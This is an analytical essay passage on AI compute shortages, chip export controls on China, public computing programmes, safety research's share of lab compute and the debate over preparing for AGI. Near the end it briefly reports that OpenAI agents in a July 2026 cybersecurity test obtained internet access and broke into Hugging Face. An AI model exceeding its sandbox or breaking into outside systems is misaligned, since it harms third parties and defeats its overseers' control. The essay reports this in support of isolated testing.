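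DeepSeek used several methods to save compute or make up for the H800's slow links to other chips. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It also set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

IAPS says DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost. This is impressive but close to the general trend. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier, and costs fall about elevenfold in that time if algorithmic efficiency triples and compute per dollar grows 30% each year. Dario Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025, though he runs a competing company and supports export controls.

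V3 is also weak evidence that a company can do without advanced chips, because DeepSeek had many of them. Its parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the controls. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including some with reduced performance made for the Chinese market.

Chinese developers have said they are short of compute. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having been trained with less compute than leading American models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote large amounts to research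 for its next generation of models.

Chinese companies have had visible trouble running and training models, though they may prefer to blame chips rather than their own methods. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot AI publicly acknowledged complaints that its Kimi K2 model was slow after releasing it in July 2025. The article suggests that chip shortages help explain why Chinese companies release their models for anyone to download, since other companies can then run them. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's.

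### How large the gap is, and why

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, puts the current gap at about six and a half months. These figures compare released models. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the labs themselves may be larger.

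The gap in compute is much wider. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. If a leading lab's training compute and algorithmic efficiency together improve twelvefold a year, a country with the same methods but a sixteenth of the compute should be about 13 months behind. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the think tank reached the same figure using the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that it credits distillation with closing about half of the gap.

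Chinese labs must have made up for about a fourfold disadvantage in compute to be only six and a half months behind. Distillation is one likely reason. They could also have spent less on experiments by following published research, found better methods of their own, or used more compute than outsiders know about. The size of the gap alone does not show which of these explanations are correct.

It is also unclear how much of the sixteenfold difference comes from the controls, because Chinese companies have less money. Heffernan cites projections that the largest American cloud companies will invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for their Chinese counterparts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Without controls, the United States would probably still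 have several times as much compute as China. But Chinese companies might invest more if they could buy better chips, so the effects of money and controls are hard to separate.

Epoch's series starts in 2023, after the first controls, so it cannot be used to compare the gap before and after them. Stockpiled chips also delayed the controls' effect, and the rules changed almost every year after they were introduced.

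### Whether the controls worked

People who think the controls worked point to how little compute China can produce itself. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Huawei would produce only 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even under what it considered very aggressive assumptions, including 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's actual 2025 output matched the 800,000 figure, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia.

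Critics of export controls argue that scarcity made Chinese developers more inventive. IAPS quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who predicted that China would eventually combine efficient methods with advanced chips of its own. IAPS replies that if scarcity were an advantage, companies would be selling their chips instead of buying more. That is a good answer for companies, but Villasenor's argument is about a country, which might build a chip industry faster when it cannot import chips.

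There is some evidence that export controls have sped up chip development in China. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) links the two. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, whereas the Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's AI compute in 2027. But China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls began in 2022, and the controls also block equipment and memory that the industry needs. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

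The November 2026 rule may provide a clearer test. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced training, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each 10% of the rented compute that the rule blocks delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. To cause the six-month delay in the article's title, the rule would have to block a little over half of the rented compute.

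Six months of compute growth produces less than six months of AI progress, because better methods also contribute. Losing all their rented compute would leave Chinese labs with two-thirds of their total. If their compute otherwise doubles each year and their efficiency triples, that would set them back less than three months. The delay could be longer if they also had to run fewer experiments, or shorter if they smuggled more chips or copied more from American models.

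The Chinese case gives limited evidence about how a compute shortage would affect the arrival of AGI. A lab at the frontier has nobody ahead to copy, so a similar shortage would probably slow it more than it slows Chinese labs. The case is better evidence that chip controls alone will not keep an AI capability in one country for long.

### Public computing programmes

Governments also try to give more researchers access to compute. In January 2024, the United States launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the National Science Foundation. The pilot gives researchers access to government supercomputers and to services donated by companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of support and Microsoft $20 million. A federal task force had proposed a full programme costing $2.6 billion over six years, but Congress did not fund it on that scale. President Biden's 2025 budget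 requested $30 million for the pilot.

Britain bought its own supercomputer, Isambard-AI, which fully opened in Bristol in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as powerful as an H100 for AI. The table compares both programmes with OpenAI, using Epoch AI's estimate of the company's chips.

| | Money | Compute in H100-equivalents | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | $30 million requested for 2025, plus donated services | Roughly 4,000 to 5,000 in early outside estimates | More than 600 projects and about 6,000 students by autumn 2025 |
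| Isambard-AI | £225 million | About 5,400 | Researchers in universities, companies and government, who apply for time |
| OpenAI | About $16 billion spent on compute in 2025 | About 1.7 million at the end of 2025 | Its staff and customers |

OpenAI spent as much on compute in one week of 2025 as Britain spent on Isambard-AI. The British government plans to expand its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a fifteenth of what OpenAI had in 2025.

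Public programmes can still support a lot of research. If the NAIRR pilot divided its chips equally among 600 projects, each would have about seven, more than the median of four used in published papers on foundation models. Seven chips are enough to study the internals of a small or medium-sized open model, build new tests, adapt a model to a scientific problem or compare training methods at small scale. On Isambard-AI, the UK-LLM project has trained models that work in Welsh, a language with too few speakers to attract much investment from a frontier lab.

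Isambard-AI is too small for the largest training runs. If all its chips worked on one job at 40% of full speed, it could repeat the training of Llama 3 8B in about four days and reach 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks, but repeating Grok 4's training would take more than seven years. In practice, hundreds of researchers share the machine, so nobody can use it to test whether a new method works at frontier scale.

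Academics have reported dropping projects more often for lack of people or data than for lack of compute, so more chips would not save every project. Public programmes are therefore a reasonable way to widen research, but they are poorly suited to competing with frontier labs.

### Compute for safety research

Inside a frontier lab, safety researchers compete for chips with colleagues who are trying to make models more capable. Anthropic measured how it divided its compute during the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took 6% of the compute used for AI research and development, according to Infobae, and 12% of the research compute directed by AI agents. This work includes evaluations, alignment research, which tries to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside them.

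These figures, 6% to 12%, are safety research's share of Anthropic's research compute. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* misleadingly describes them as the share of the company's computing resources that went to safety monitoring, but safety research includes much more than monitoring. In 2025 research and training took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending. If that was still true in July 2026, the 6% for safety was less than 4% of the company's total.

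A single week may also be unrepresentative. Suppose safety work uses 6 of 100 units of compute, and then a training run using 30 units ends. Safety's share rises to 8.6%, even though safety work still uses only 6 units. A large training run uses much compute but few agents, which may partly explain the difference between 6% and 12%.

The share also depends on how Anthropic classifies each project. An evaluation may help a company find dangerous abilities and improve its model, and teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer and more useful. Anthropic calls its figures conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A low share could mean that safety researchers have all the chips they can use, or that they have to give up important experiments.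 Knowing how many safety experiments the company turned down or delayed for lack of chips would help determine which is true.

In absolute terms, 6% is a lot of compute. If 60% of Anthropic's million or more H100-equivalents were used for research, 6% of that research compute would be at least 36,000 H100-equivalents, more than six times as many as Isambard-AI has. Few of the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 could use nearly that much unless they worked at a frontier lab.

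In July 2023 OpenAI created a superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which aimed to find within four years ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". In one project, the team used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise the training of GPT-4, to test whether a weak supervisor can guide a much stronger system. An outside researcher without access to GPT-4's training could not have run this experiment.

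Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team they had led and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that its research had become harder. Citing about half a dozen people, Fortune reported that the team never received anything close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

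Even if OpenAI had kept the promise exactly, the team's share would have shrunk quickly, because the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute then grew fourfold a year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total a year later and about 0.3% by July 2026. OpenAI also never published a delivery schedule or a way for outsiders to check that the team received the compute. Anthropic's 6% has the advantage of being a measurement instead of a promise, but the company has not committed to keeping the share at that level. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to change if companies coordinated to slow development.

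The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for the share of compute that AI companies use for safety research, with auditors inside the companies to check it. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish almost all the code and results produced with that compute. A company would then have little reason to use it for secret work on capabilities, because competitors would get the results too. However, some safety research reveals how to get around a model's safeguards or make it more capable, so regulators would have to decide what companies could keep secret. Companies would have an incentive to ask for broad exceptions.

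## The argument over priorities: present limits or preparation for AGI

Governments have limited money, expert staff and legislative time for AI policy, and people disagree about how much of these should go to preparing for AGI. One argument for dealing with present problems first is that shortages of chips, data or researchers could delay AGI. Several other well-known arguments against focusing on AGI have little to do with shortages, and some preparations are worth making even if AGI is a long way off.

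### The case for preparing now

Chan and colleagues make a detailed case for early preparation. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that new rules would affect. They accept that compute or data might stop AI research from accelerating, and that AI could surpass people in a few fields long before it does so generally. But they worry that an acceleration could come faster than governments can build defences. For example, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but people have to make, distribute and inject a vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself.

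Their first priority is to let governments see what happens inside the labs. Companies would report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, how much of the research those systems do, and how they oversee that work. These figures, many of which economists now have to guess, would also show how tightly compute limits AI research. Auditors could work inside some companies, much as the US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants.

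Chan and colleagues also want governments to develop ways to steer and constrain an acceleration. They suggest limits on its pace, powers to pause particular research jobs in data centres, and isolated networks for risky tests. Governments could use prizes, tax incentives or allocations of compute to encourage safety research and treatments for neglected diseases. Countries could reduce the risk of conflict by sharing incident reports and running war games.

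The remaining priority is to help society adapt. This includes emergency plans, better medical defences against biological attacks, and government agencies that use AI to respond faster. It also includes legal limits on how governments use AI, and access to AI for citizens' groups that look for abuses. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these powers could be abused. For example, a government could slow down every company except one it favours.

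### The case that use will set the pace

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines.

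Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Some people became more sympathetic to their view when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many in 2025. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied that these people may have misunderstood it, since a disappointing model is weak evidence of how quickly organisations adopt AI.

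"AI as Normal Technology" mainly recommends resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. It rejects nonproliferation, its term for policies that restrict who can obtain powerful AI, because they are hard to enforce and leave a few companies in control.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) update their earlier position. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but they don't treat slow institutions as a reason to relax. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for instance, they ask whether regulators can make testing faster. They also accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

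This brings them closer to Chan and colleagues, who also want better measurements of how far AI has automated AI research, but the two groups still disagree about what would follow from that automation. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It might overcome many of them, but even a brilliant AI that redesigned a drug trial might have to wait five years to learn whether the drug causes harm after five years.

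### The case against AGI as a research goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) discuss what researchers should aim for, not when AGI will arrive. They argue that the term gives a false impression of agreement. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, but its 2023 agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An AI system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

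Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe five other problems that the pursuit of AGI makes worse. Vague goals lead to claims that nobody can test. Researchers present choices about values as purely technical. They pursue goals because of money or luck. Calling a system "general" lets its developers put off deciding what it is for. The people AI affects, experts from other fields, and researchers without large amounts of compute are left out of choosing goals.

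They recommend more specific goals, a greater variety of them, and wider participation in choosing them. For example, they suggest dividing compute more evenly among different kinds of AI research. They conclude that a better definition of AGI would not be enough, because a single grand goal would still work against variety and the term now carries too much hype.

Scarce compute strengthens this argument, because chips used to pursue AGI are unavailable for other work. But the companies pursuing AGI pay for most of those chips. Universities and public funders could follow the paper's advice without changing what OpenAI or Anthropic builds. A government that agreed with the paper would still need to decide how to prepare for what those companies might produce.

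### What shortages do and do not support

People who discount concerns about AGI may believe that its development will be slow, that people will be slow to use it, that the concept is unclear, or that focusing on it distracts from present harms. Shortages of compute, data and talent directly support only the belief that development will be slow.

Compute limits have some effect on how quickly people use AI, as Anthropic's usage limits showed. But Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* (2026) cites a PwC survey in which only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. The column describes companies that pay for the most advanced features even though few of their employees use them, a problem that more chips would not fix.

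Slow adoption in most workplaces is also weak evidence about AI research, because AI companies adopt their own tools quickly. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months. Slow adoption does not prevent misuse either. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but not to ignore cyberattacks or an acceleration of research inside a lab.

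A shortage of chips is not evidence that AGI is an unclear concept. The lack of clarity is a problem for forecasts, but governments can prepare for specific abilities without agreeing on what AGI means. Chan and colleagues propose measuring the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast efficiency improves. These measures have the kind of specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for, although Chan and colleagues admit that an "intelligence explosion" is hard to define precisely.

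Many people who work on AI's present effects share the concern about attention. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September, as they had at least once a year since 2023. This is one writer's impression, and nobody has shown how much work on other problems the safety discussion displaced. Narayanan and Kapoor note that US state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024, which suggests that lawmakers were not ignoring AI's other effects, although the count does not show what the bills covered.

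The shortage of technical experts in government supports the concern that planning for AGI takes attention away from current AI systems, because an official who spends a year on AGI plans cannot spend it inspecting hiring software. Hiring more experts would ease this conflict, but a chip shortage at OpenAI would not.

### Whether limits buy time

Even if shortages delay AGI, the delay may be short. If slower growth in training compute made a year's progress take 15 months, an ability that was three years away would arrive nine months later than expected. The European Union, by comparison, took more than four years to go from its first draft of the AI Act to enforceable duties for general-purpose models.

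A shortage can also end quickly. Suppose a lab's training compute only doubles in one year because memory chips are scarce, then grows eightfold the next year after new factories open. The lab is then back on its old path of fourfold yearly growth. If efficiency triples each year, the lab makes about 0.7 years of normal progress in the first year and 1.3 in the second. Governments that had adjusted to the slower pace would then have less time than usual to react.

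A compute shortage can also slow preparations for AGI, because a lab short of compute may cut safety experiments first. If so, a nine-month delay would produce less than nine months of additional safety research.

A delay in the arrival of AGI helps only if governments use the extra time to prepare. If officials respond to a nine-month delay by starting their preparations nine months later, they will be no better prepared.

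### A worked decision

Suppose preparing for AGI takes three years and costs 1 unit, and there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives in that time. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of AGI, multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid, is greater than the cost. At 40%, preparation has to avoid a loss of more than 2.5 units (1 ÷ 0.4). If shortages of compute, data or talent cut the chance to 10%, it has to avoid a loss of more than 10 units (1 ÷ 0.1).

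The shortages have made the test four times harder to pass, but it may still be easy. Preparation that costs $10 billion passes if it would prevent a loss of more than $100 billion, or about 0.3 per cent of annual US output. But if it has only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, the loss has to exceed $1 trillion.

This simple version leaves out AGI that arrives after the third year, when the preparations would be finished and most useful. Suppose AGI would cause a loss of 20 units, and finished preparations would avoid all of it and unfinished ones half. The shortages remove a 30% chance of AGI from the first three years, and the table compares starting now with starting in three years, depending on what happens to that 30%.

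| When AGI might arrive | Expected loss avoided by starting now | By starting in three years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance in years 1–3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10% in years 1–3, 30% in years 4–6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 10% in years 1–3, 30% after year 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

If the shortages delay AGI by about three years, the gain from starting preparations now does not change, because a government that waited would still not have finished preparing when AGI arrived. Waiting becomes much more attractive if the delay is long enough for a government to start late and still finish. The length of the delay can therefore matter more than how much the chance of AGI in the next three years falls.

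### Objections to such sums

These probabilities are invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that real estimates of AI risk are not much better. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but nobody has a similar record or precise model for AGI. Forecasts therefore vary, even among colleagues at the AI Futures Project.

Refusing to give a number does not remove the uncertainty, because a government that does nothing also relies on a guess about what will happen. But the objection is much stronger against expensive policies. If the chance of AGI could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, a reporting rule that costs $100 million has to avoid a loss of between $250 million and $10 billion to break even, while a policy that costs $100 billion has to avoid a loss of between $250 billion and $10 trillion. The reporting rule could be worthwhile across the whole range,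 but the case for the expensive policy depends heavily on the probability.

Very large losses cause a different problem. If someone values human survival at a trillion units, even a one-in-a-billion chance of saving it would justify spending up to 1,000 units. Almost any policy passes this test, so the test cannot help a government choose between policies.

The sum also omits costs that are hard to express in money. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI. They also think a democratic government should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. This is a strong objection to banning a type of model, but a weaker one to asking a large company how much of its research is done by AI.

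Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. Licences for powerful AI might protect the public from a dangerous system, but if no such system appears, they will mainly have protected large companies from competition. Suppose this did a further 2 units of harm whenever AGI did not arrive. With a 10% chance of AGI, this adds 1.8 units to the expected harm from preparing, so preparation has to avoid a loss of 28 units instead of 10.

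Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. This is a good way to choose where to begin, but it is less helpful for a danger that can be confirmed only after it has done serious damage. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, provided the evidence for it is stronger.

### Which policies depend on AGI being near

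Chan and colleagues present their measures as preparation for a sudden acceleration, but several would be useful without one. The table sorts these and other policies by what they would achieve in each case.

| Policy | If AGI is near | If AGI is distant or AI spreads slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Useful on either view** | | |
| Reports and audits of automated AI research | Warn of an acceleration | Help prevent false alarms |
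| Technical experts in government | Can judge the warnings | Can enforce ordinary AI rules |
| Cyber and biological defences | Limit harm from far more capable AI | Limit harm from human attackers and natural outbreaks |
| Isolated tests of AI agents | Make it harder for AI to escape control | Prevent break-ins by present systems |
| **Pay only if AGI is near** | | |
| Waiting periods and limits on how fast abilities rise | Give people time to test and respond | Delay useful products |
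| International agreements on the pace of AI | Reduce the pressure to race | Use up diplomatic effort for little gain |
| War games about a sudden acceleration | Let officials practise | Teach little that is useful |
| **Conflict with other aims** | | |
| Subsidies for very large data centres | Speed up what other rules try to slow | Make AI cheaper to use |
| Open release of powerful models | Makes dangerous abilities impossible to recall | Increases competition and helps defenders |
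| Chip export controls | May preserve a lead that leaves time for caution | Reduce trade and competition |

People with very different expectations already support some measures that are useful either way. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025), writers from both camps agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and they support openness by developers, independent audits, and governments able to track AI progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, calls tracking the automation of AI research and the obstacles to it "a relatively modest measure" that could bring disproportionate benefits.

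Isolated testing belongs with these measures because, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a cybersecurity test obtained internet access and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. A company has good reason to prevent such break-ins even if AGI is 50 years away.

Evidence about shortages of compute, data and talent should mostly affect policies that are worthwhile only if AGI is near. If AI is improving slowly, a waiting period delays useful products and prevents little harm. But governments can build a tool long before they use it. Inspectors would need years to develop reliable ways of checking whether rival countries are keeping an agreement, and the research would cost far less than a slowdown.

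Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a RAND strategy in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open. The strategy includes emergency plans for a crisis and technology for verifying possible agreements. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, also consider some preparation justified, though they find it unclear how much automation will speed up AI progress. But officials may use a tool because they have it, so a law that lets them pause research should specify what evidence would justify a pause.

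Export controls are harder to assign to one side of this argument. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor included them among the nonproliferation policies they opposed. In May 2026, they called the controls a modest intervention on which reasonable people can disagree, but doubted that they could keep dangerous abilities from spreading. The controls may preserve an American lead that makes a slowdown politically easier, but they also make China less likely to trust an agreement with the United States, and a lasting slowdown would probably require such an agreement.

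Narayanan and Kapoor describe a trade-off in releasing open models. It reduces dependence on a few companies and lets more people study AI and build defences, but nobody can take a model back once others have copied it. They recommend cautiously supporting open models for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course would protect people only from models not yet released.

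Expanding compute conflicts most directly with attempts to slow its use. Under Tadepalli's formula, doubling a lab's research compute speeds up progress by about 37%, which adds more than four months of progress in a year. A single 90-day waiting period could remove at most three months. A government could reduce the conflict by subsidising only data centres that accept inspections and have a tested way to pause research jobs. It could also direct public compute to universities and to the neglected safety research that Musser wanted to support, since these projects use too few chips to affect frontier progress much.
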